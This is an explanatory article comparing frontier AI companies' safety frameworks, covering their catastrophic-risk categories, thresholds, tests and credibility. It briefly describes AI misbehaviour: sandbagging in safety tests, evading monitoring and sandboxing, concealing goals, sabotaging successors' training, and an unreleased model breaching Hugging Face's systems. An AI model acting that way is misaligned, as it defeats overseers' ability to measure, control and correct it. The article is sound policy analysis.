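# Shared Catastrophic Risk Categories Among AI Developers and the Credibility of Voluntary Risk Assessment

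## What frontier safety frameworks are and how they arose

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a frontier developer explains how it tests its models for severe risks and how it responds to the results. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Some also cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot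 reliably correct or stop it.

Most frameworks are built around conditional promises. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay release or further development if necessary to prepare them. People who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive can all accept such a promise, because it requires little beyond testing until the capability appears.

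### The parts of a framework

METR breaks the frameworks down into nine elements and counts how many of the twelve contain each.

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The level of model ability at which it strengthens its protections | 9 |
| Weight security | How it prevents theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs | 11 |
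| Deployment safeguards | How it stops users from drawing on dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it would stop or withhold a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it would stop building the model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How its testers bring out the model's best performance | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Who checks that it follows the policy | 12 |
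| Updates | How it revises the policy | 12 |

The count records whether a policy addresses a subject, not how strictly. METR warns that some of the policies differ substantially. For example, much of Cohere's and Nvidia's policies concerns harms in particular fields of use rather than catastrophe alone.

### One model, from threat model to release

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose model called Heron. Its framework lists biological weapons as a risk category, a named kind of severe harm that the company tracks. Testers need more detail than the category provides, so the company writes a threat model, which describes a path from the model's ability to the harm and specifies who acts, how, and against whom. In this threat model, a few people with some scientific training but no weapons experience use Heron in place of an expert adviser. They ask it what went wrong after each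 failed step, until they have a pathogen to release in a city. Some specialists could do this already, but the company worries that Heron would greatly increase the number of people who can.

Next the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger protections. For Heron, it borrows an example from the Carnegie Endowment, in which the model can advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A company could instead set a limit on the risk itself, as a probability or an expected number of deaths. Companies have mostly used capability as a proxy for risk, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum observed in its *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They do so because they can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate the odds of an attack.

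The next step is evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. Here the testers want to measure Heron's uplift, meaning the help it gives a person beyond what that person could do without it. Ideally, they would give two groups of determined novices the same laboratory equipment, textbooks and search engines, give one group Heron as well, tell both to make and release the weapon, and compare how often they succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, though these are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model, then turn the transcripts into questions for the real model. Most often they test whether the model can answer questions about biology and chemistry.

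Those quick tests are informative mainly when a model fails them. They are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be able to replace an expert, but one that does well may or may not be. A bad score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a good one, with better prompts, extra tools and further training. A good score can mislead if the model has memorised similar problems. For these reasons, a developer may leave a buffer and strengthen its protections when the results suggest that the model is near the threshold.

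Suppose Heron diagnoses failed experiments about as well as a specialist does. That does not show that novices with Heron would succeed, but the company can no longer argue from its tests that they would fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this situation at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which applied stronger safeguards to new models because internal testing could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons.

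A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk once a model has crossed a threshold. The company trains Heron to refuse dangerous requests, monitors its use and restricts access, then has a red team (testers who play the attacker) try to get the forbidden advice out of it. The company also has to protect the weights, since anyone who obtains them can train the refusals away. For the same reason, publishing the weights of a model like Heron would give up much of this protection.

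If the red team fails and the weights are secure, the company releases Heron. If the red team keeps succeeding, the company's own policy requires it to hold the model back. If the company cannot secure the weights either, it should stop developing models with this capability until it can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a version of this sequence, in which a model needs one safety review before employees can use it and another before wider release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back when it needed more time to meet its standards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) had announced that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards.

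In Heron's case, the same company wrote the threat model, set the threshold, ran the tests, judged the safeguards and decided on release. Outsiders may help with any of these steps, but under a purely voluntary policy the developer chooses whether to invite them and what to show them.

### From a proposal to twelve frameworks

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy", where scaling means making AI systems more capable. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to state which observations would make further scaling unsafe, which protections they would need, how they would catch early warnings, whether they were prepared to pause, and how others could verify all this. METR hoped that adopting such a policy would be "a strong and reliable signal" that a developer would notice danger and react to it.

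METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It also allowed for an exception in which a developer might, in some circumstances, continue scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals' scaling unacceptable and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. METR said the developer should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

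Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023, according to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2, where a model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but gives no practical help beyond what a search engine provides. Level 3 covered models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy, and Anthropic left level 4 undefined. The policy required the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Anthropic hoped that other developers would adopt the same system, creating a "race to the top" in which competition rewarded whoever solved the safety problems first.

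Also in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. The joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, lists aims that include safety research, common best practices and exchanging information with governments. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit that is funded by fees from its member firms, has an operating board made up of their representatives, and does not lobby.

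Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed: ten of the twelve developers in METR's count (all but Magic and Nvidia), together with Mistral AI, Inflection AI, IBM, Samsung Electronics, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, is most specific about thresholds. Signatories promised to:

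- set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how they chose them, with concrete examples;
- take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate";
- monitor how close a model comes to a threshold, and whether it has crossed it;
- in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

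The text leaves much to the companies. It does not list the catastrophic risks that frameworks must cover, so each signatory had to choose its own. A company may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, though it should share more detail with trusted actors. It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its risk assessments.

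In November 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published its *Components* brief, which it presented as a preliminary consensus among member firms. The Forum recommended that frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. It saw no broad consensus yet on other domains, such as increasingly autonomous systems.

01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined the original sixteen signatories after the summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what the signatories have published, lists frameworks from twelve of the twenty. The documents keep changing. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its own in the summer of 2026. Some of the duties have since become law, notably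 in California. Senate Bill 53, which Ziosi (2026) discusses in *Trust but Verify*, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

### The argument from shared risks to trust

Many people involved see this history as one of agreement. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said the Seoul commitments establish that the major AI companies "agree on basic safety standards". In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum cited the twelve published frameworks as evidence of "a growing industry consensus on responsible development practices", while acknowledging significant variation in how companies implement them.

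A related but stronger claim, which neither statement makes, is that the public can trust AI companies' risk assessments of their own models because these competitors have settled on the same dangers. This argument has five premises.

1. The companies name the same risks.
2. The same name means the same trigger and the same response.
3. The agreement reflects independent judgement about the risks.
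4. A company that has named a trigger will act on it when acting is costly.
5. Outsiders can tell whether it did.

Therefore the companies' voluntary risk assessments deserve trust.

Here, an assessment deserves trust if it is credible, meaning that an outsider has good reason to believe it given the company's incentives and what the outsider can check. If a premise is false, a company's assessment could still be correct, but it would need support beyond the agreement between frameworks. The premises can also hold in part, such as for biological weapons but not for loss of control, or for one company but not another.

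The argument depends on the companies naming the same risks. If they do not, one company may list a danger that the others never test for, and an outsider who reads twelve frameworks must assess twelve separate opinions.

Two frameworks could use the same name for a risk category but define it differently. One developer might strengthen its protections when a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, while another might do so only when a model can help an expert design a new one. Both could truthfully report that a model is below their biological threshold, but the reports would mean different things. The frameworks would then have converged on the names of the categories but not on the thresholds, the measurements or the required responses.

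Agreement among companies on a list of dangers is evidence that the list is right only to the extent that they could have disagreed. If twelve companies studied the dangers independently and arrived at the same list, outsiders would have some reason to trust it. A list taken from a common template might still be correct, but each additional company that adopted it would add almost no evidence of that.

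A developer could name the right risk and set a sensible threshold, but then decide that the test results were ambiguous or that the threshold needed revising when a rival was about to release a model and investors were waiting. If companies behave this way, outsiders can use a framework to predict what a company will do only when it has little to lose by being cautious, but they most need to know what it will do under commercial pressure.

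If outsiders cannot tell whether a developer acted on its trigger, they cannot distinguish one that kept its promise from one that only claims it did. This also hurts careful developers, because they cannot earn trust by their conduct. The usual remedy is external verification, in which a party that the developer does not control sees the underlying evidence and checks the developer's claims.

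## Which catastrophic risks the companies name

Companies can only list the same risks if they have similar ideas of what makes a harm catastrophic. OpenAI has published the most explicit test. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reserves its closest attention for capabilities whose risks meet five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
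2. **Measurable.** It can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could already bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to head it off after the triggering event.

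Biological weapons easily meet OpenAI's criteria. A model could coach a novice through laboratory work that the novice could not have managed with a search engine, and testers can check how well it does so. The resulting pathogen could kill thousands, and nobody could recall it after its release. OpenAI calls the capabilities that meet its criteria "tracked categories". A capability that doesn't meet them can still become a "research category", which OpenAI studies while it works on the threat model and the tests.

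The criteria concern the kind of harm as well as its size. Mass unemployment could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would probably arrive over years, giving governments time to respond, so it is unlikely to meet the fifth criterion. A danger that nobody knows how to test for fails the second criterion, however large it might be.

Legal definitions set a much lower threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have acted in one of the ways the law specifies. These include giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and acting without meaningful human oversight to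 carry out a cyberattack or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act instead names four "systemic risks":

- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to obtain or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
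- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Suppose a model like Heron helped someone carry out a chemical attack that killed 200 people. That death toll is four times California's figure and far below OpenAI's. Anthropic gives no figure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" generally to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it deals with statutory definitions in separate documents.

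### Twelve lists compared

In December 2025, METR recorded the risks covered by all twelve frameworks. Since then, Anthropic has moved from version 2.2 of its policy to version 3.4, and Google DeepMind from version 3.0 to 3.1. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same categories as before, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI had begun rewriting its framework but still applied the April 2025 version when it classified Astra on 1 September 2026.

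The table uses the current versions for those three companies. The other nine rows follow METR's survey, so they may not reflect later changes. "Level" means the company describes an ability or a test result for that risk and ties a response to it. "Named" means the company mentions the risk but sets no such level. "Studied" marks OpenAI's research categories, which the totals exclude.

| Developer | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI R&D | Loss of control or misalignment | Nuclear or radiological weapons | Manipulation | Autonomous replication |
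|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Level | – | Level | Level | – | – | – |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Level | Level | Level | Studied | Studied | – | Studied |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Level | Level | Level | Level | Level | Level | – |
| Magic | Level | Level | Level | – | – | – | Level |
| Naver | Named | – | – | Named | – | – | – |
| Meta | Level | Level | – | – | – | – | – |
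| G42 | Level | Level | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cohere | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | Level | Level | Level | – | Level | – | – |
| Amazon | Level | Level | Level | – | Level | – | – |
| xAI | Level | Named | – | Level | Named | – | – |
| Nvidia | Named | Named | – | – | Named | Named | – |
| **Total, level or named** | **11** | **9** | **6** | **4** | **5** | **2** | **1** |
| **Total, level only** | **9** | **7** | **6** | **3** | **3** | **1** | **1** |
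| Total in December 2025, level or named | 11 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The companies agree most on biological and chemical weapons, which all of them except Cohere name, and they agree fairly well on cyberattacks. Half name automated AI R&D. Only five (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) name all three of these risks. Every other risk is named by fewer than half the companies.

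Anthropic made all the changes since December 2025. It removed its rows for cyberattacks and for nuclear and radiological weapons, and added one for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Counting only entries that describe a level lowers several totals. Biological and chemical weapons fall from eleven companies to nine, and cyberattacks fall from nine to seven. Naver gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse, without a level. Nvidia describes its entries as potential risks, and the categories it considers relevant depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy. xAI names cyber weapons, but it relied on its basic refusal policy because outside tests placed its models below a human professional. Automated AI R&D stays at six because every company that names it also describes a level.

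Even this reading is generous in places. It counts Google DeepMind's manipulation level, which the company called "exploratory" in the September 2025 version, and its misalignment levels, which it called "illustrative". Without those two entries, no company would have a level for manipulation and only Anthropic and xAI would have one for loss of control.

Totals can also hide how far two particular companies agree. One way to measure this is to divide the number of categories that both companies name by the number that at least one of them names. In December 2025, Anthropic named four of the table's categories: biological or chemical weapons, nuclear or radiological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI R&D. OpenAI tracked three of those four, so the overlap was 3/4, or 75%. Anthropic's current list has biological or chemical weapons, automated AI R&D and misalignment. The two companies now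 share two categories out of four:

overlap = 2 / 4 = 50%

The figure depends on how finely one divides the risks. If nuclear and radiological weapons are counted within a single CBRN category, the overlap was 3/3 in December 2025 and has since fallen from 100% to 50%. The figure also depends on whether one counts weak entries. Anthropic's older policy listed cyber operations only as a capability that needed investigation, and had not yet set a level for it. Without that entry, the December overlap in the table's categories is 50%, the same as now. Two of the most prominent developers thus share between half and all of their listed risks, depending on the date and the counting rule.

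### Loss of control and automated AI R&D

The categories in these lists include harms, abilities and causes. A biological attack is a harm. Automated AI R&D is an ability that harms nobody directly but could produce dangerous models faster than people can test them. Misalignment is a possible cause of many harms. Companies that worry about the same event can therefore put it in different categories.

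Three of the four companies that list loss of control or misalignment look for different things. Anthropic is concerned with AI systems that people rely on heavily, have access to sensitive assets, and can pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Such a system might commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence people use to judge its safety.

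In its September 2025 version, Google DeepMind considers whether a model understands its own situation and can evade oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control. xAI tests a model's honesty under pressure and its tendency to flatter users. A model could be perfectly honest in xAI's tests and still have the abilities that concern Google DeepMind, or be dishonest in them and lack those abilities.

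OpenAI has no tracked category for loss of control, but it plans for the danger. For the risks it tracks, it considers harm caused by a malicious user with the model's help and harm caused by a misaligned model acting by itself. Its cybersecurity category includes models that could get past the company's own monitoring and sandboxing (running a program in a closed environment that limits what it can reach). Its research categories include "undermining safeguards" and "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use. If OpenAI finds that a model can sandbag, it plans either to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a conservative upper limit on the model's ability.

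This arrangement may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the revision of its safety rules after an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that deception and unauthorised access would create increasingly serious risks as models improve, and that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and combines monitoring, alignment and security across training and release. That approach could give loss of control a more prominent place, but the announcement does not set out new categories.

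Automated AI R&D raises the same difficulty. OpenAI made it a separate tracked category because rapid self-improvement could be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to undo. Anthropic argues that it could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. Meta does not list it as a risk, but considers it when testing for other risks because it might enhance a model's abilities. The EU Code names self-improvement, self-replication and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible sources of loss of control.

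Combining loss of control, automated AI R&D and autonomous replication into one category, as the Code does, would double the count for loss of control from four of the twelve companies to eight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon, Naver and xAI each name at least one of the three risks. The table therefore understates agreement where companies treat a shared concern under different headings, though it also overstates agreement where they name a risk vaguely.

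### Risks that companies have moved down their lists

Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running. Magic lists it as a separate danger. The company imagines a model with access to its own weights that commits cybercrime when prompted and spends the proceeds on any number of copies of itself.

Anthropic once used this ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, where it would test the model further and speed up its preparations. It said it had wanted a threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that the ability, at the level it first considered, did not require the stronger standard. The current policy has no separate row for it.

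OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it split its old "model autonomy" category in three. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category and moved autonomous replication and long-range autonomy to its research categories, saying the threat models for those two were not yet mature enough.

These changes may be signs that the companies are learning. Early lists contained guesses, and keeping the bad ones would waste testers' time. But both companies report their conclusions in a few sentences, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the danger is smaller than the companies first thought or just harder to specify.

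OpenAI gave more detailed reasons for moving nuclear and radiological weapons. Basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but building a working weapon also requires fissile material, specialised equipment, and extensive classified expertise. A company therefore cannot fully study how much its model would help unless it works in a classified setting. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about such weapons, tests those refusals, and plans to consult US national security officials.

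This reasoning combines two claims that support different conclusions. The risk from AI is low if physical barriers would stop an attacker regardless of the model's output, but it is unknown if the company cannot study the question without classified information. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and says it will prioritize nuclear risks in its research.

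Other companies keep the broader label CBRN, but their tests may not cover everything it includes, so the label alone doesn't show that a company has measured nuclear risk. xAI names CBRN weapons, but the threshold it describes concerns questions about biology and chemistry. Similarly, OpenAI uses its biological tests as the indicator for its whole biological and chemical category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

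### Cohere's different kind of list

METR records two groups of harms in Cohere's framework: malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as insecure code and results that illegally discriminate.

These harms are serious, but most would be individual cases of wrongdoing or faulty output, far smaller than the disasters OpenAI's criteria describe. They can also occur with models well below the frontier. Nvidia lists both kinds of harm, including unlawful discrimination "at-scale" alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

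Counting Cohere's concern with malware as a cyberattack category would raise the total from nine to ten. The table leaves it out because METR uses the category for models that automate or enhance attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, while Cohere's entry covers malicious code in general. This choice matters less than the fact that Cohere and Anthropic can both truthfully say they have published a frontier safety framework when their lists have no category in common.

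### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own in September. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the addition as a new category for persuasiveness. Google DeepMind is concerned that people could misuse a highly manipulative model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

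OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion risks do not fit its framework's definition of severe harm and that many of them need remedies across society. A company can refuse to help a political campaign, for example, but it cannot by itself give voters a reliable way to tell whether a video is genuine. OpenAI supports industry standards and state legislation on recording where online content comes from. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

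Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

Google DeepMind argues for keeping the category because AI is becoming part of everyday life, so the company needs to know whether people can use it to manipulate others. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments meant to measure this danger. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes and then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group had a baseline without AI, one encountered a model that the researchers had explicitly steered, and one encountered a model without explicit steering. The researchers then measured attitudes again and looked for changes in behaviour. The company wants to know both how well a model manipulates people and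 how readily it tries to.

Experiments like these weaken the possible objection that nobody can measure manipulation before a model's release. They do not address OpenAI's objection about severity. A change of attitude in a study is far less severe than thousands of deaths, and Google DeepMind would need a convincing threat model to show how one could lead to the other.

However, OpenAI's definition settles much of the dispute before any testing, because it counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. If a government used a model to manipulate voters and then abolished elections, few people might die and the economy might grow, but many people would still call the result a catastrophe. The companies disagree about both what models can do and which losses should count, and further testing can resolve only the first disagreement.

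The EU Code lists manipulation as one of its four risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, also includes manipulation but does not define risk levels for it.

### Risks missing from the lists

None of the twelve companies has a category for concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to seize or entrench control over a country or the world. None has a category for mass surveillance or mass unemployment either.

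Anthropic comes closest to including concentration of power. Its automated R&D category covers research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI, where rapid progress could disrupt "the global balance of power". For now the company tests only for automation of AI research, which it finds easier to assess. Once a model reaches the threshold for that capability, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even insiders with the highest level of access, explicitly including the chief executive, from using AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models.

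The companies mostly explain the purpose of their lists but not each omission. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms. Anthropic says its policy focuses on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, while its usage policy and its research on social effects address other concerns. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes its framework as a way to address risks in proportion to their severity.

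These are reasonable grounds for keeping a framework short. A company that tested for every social effect of AI might do none of the tests well. Governments and voters also have time to react to slow harms, but they may not in a pandemic.

OpenAI's criteria are less convincing as grounds for leaving out concentration of power. A coup can happen quickly and be very hard to reverse, so it could meet the fifth criterion. The second and third are harder to apply, because it is hard to say what test would show that a model had become useful for seizing power, and a count of deaths or dollars does not include the loss of self-government. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest here that it does not have with bioterrorism, because its own leaders could be among the people who gain. A company that writes its own list of risks is unlikely to include this one, however large the risk is.

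### Developers without a published framework

These totals cover only companies that have published a framework. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories have no framework in METR's index, and three of those eight are Chinese developers (Zhipu.ai, 01.AI and MiniMax). None of the twelve companies in METR's survey is Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which also develop large models in China, are not Seoul signatories.

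A company's absence from METR's index does not show that it ignores catastrophic risk, because it may test for dangers without publishing a policy or describe its tests in another kind of document. But outsiders then have no framework to compare with those of other companies. Of the twenty signatories, eleven (55%) have a published framework that names biological or chemical weapons, nine (45%) have one that names cyberattacks, and six (30%) have one that names automated AI R&D.

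The twelve companies may also be unrepresentative. A company that considers catastrophic risk far-fetched has little reason to write a framework about it, so the companies that have written one probably agree with each other more than the industry does.

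## Whether a shared risk category means a shared threshold

The argument's second premise is that companies that name the same risk also act at the same point and in the same way. Frameworks can match on four things: the name of the risk, the capability threshold, the tests for whether a model has crossed it, and the response if it has. Suppose two companies both list cyberattacks and promise stronger safeguards for any model that can break into a corporate network unaided. If one company gives a model an hour to break in and the other gives it a week, they could reach opposite conclusions about whether it has crossed the threshold.

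*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI word their thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI R&D. It then tries to derive a common minimum for each risk and a shared way of measuring it. Any company could still adopt a stricter threshold. This is difficult because the frameworks change quickly. By the paper's date, 20 July 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both replaced the versions it quotes.

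### Thresholds on ability and thresholds on harm

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes two kinds of threshold besides those on a model's abilities and those on the risk itself. A compute threshold limits the computation used in training, which is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of danger because a model's size does not determine whether it is harmful. An outcome-based threshold starts from a scenario, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon, and depends on how much the model contributes to it.

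The Forum considers risk thresholds the most direct of the four. Aviation regulators use them when they set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have long records of how aircraft fail, and nobody has such records for AI.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold depends only on what a model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, instead requires that a model provide enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

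Expected harm is an average over what might happen, which one can calculate for a year as

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into mid-sized firms. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the expected harm is $100 million. The criminals then get access to Heron, which can carry out an entire break-in. Attempts rise to 1,200 and the chance of success to 15%:

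1,200 × 0.15 × $1 million = $180 million

The model has added $80 million. Heron would reach OpenAI's High level, because it automates the operation from start to finish. It would probably not reach Google DeepMind's level. Google DeepMind's wording gives no figure for "severe", but $80 million a year is far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Now suppose Heron attracts so many new criminals that attempts rise to 20,000. The expected harm becomes $3 billion, of which the model has added $2.9 billion. Heron has the same abilities in both cases, and only the assumption about its users has changed. A company that applies a harm threshold therefore has to estimate how attackers will behave, which no test of the model can measure.

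The two approaches are closer in practice than their wording suggests. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and it tests for those abilities. OpenAI chose the abilities in its thresholds because it thought they would lead to severe harm. Both companies have to judge how ability connects to harm, but OpenAI makes most of that judgment when it writes the threshold, while Google DeepMind's wording leaves more of it until the company assesses a model.

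### Biological weapons: similar wording, different tests

The companies' wording is most similar for biology. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), its members use slight variations on a single threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

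The table separates the parts of that wording as of May 2025. The comparisons for Meta and Microsoft come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

| Company | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other public research or tools |
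| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | Obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Cause a mass-casualty event | Not specified |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Carry out complex biological and chemical work | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft (Critical) | Someone with little skill | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Current tools, including models with public weights |
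| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 |

Risk labels can mislead anyone comparing companies, because the same label can mark different thresholds. Microsoft's Critical level includes a model that makes a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to develop. OpenAI rates help for novices with known threats as High. It reserves Critical for a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. An OpenAI model described as "below Critical" could therefore still give novices a level of help that Microsoft would rate as Critical.

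Whether a model crosses the threshold can also depend on which comparison in the last column is used. Suppose that 1% of determined novices could make a certain pathogen with the tools of 2021, 2% with those of 2023, 4% with today's best public models, and 5% with a new model. The chance of success with the new model is 5 times that with 2021 tools, 2.5 times that with 2023 tools, and 1.25 times that with today's public models. If "significant" help means at least doubling the chance, the new model crosses the threshold under the first two comparisons but not the third.

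A baseline that moves with the market has a further weakness, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If each of five successive models raised the novices' chance by a quarter, no single model would come close to doubling it, but together they would triple it. The Forum sees problems with a fixed baseline too. It could hold back a careful company while others release similar models with weaker safeguards, and it does not adjust for changes in the world unrelated to AI.

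No company in the table says how much help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement here, and that this may make it hard to compare safety benchmarks across companies.

The tests differ even more than the wording. Anthropic has run trials that measure how much a model improves people's written protocols. In the results that Anterola and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the published figures have no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability.

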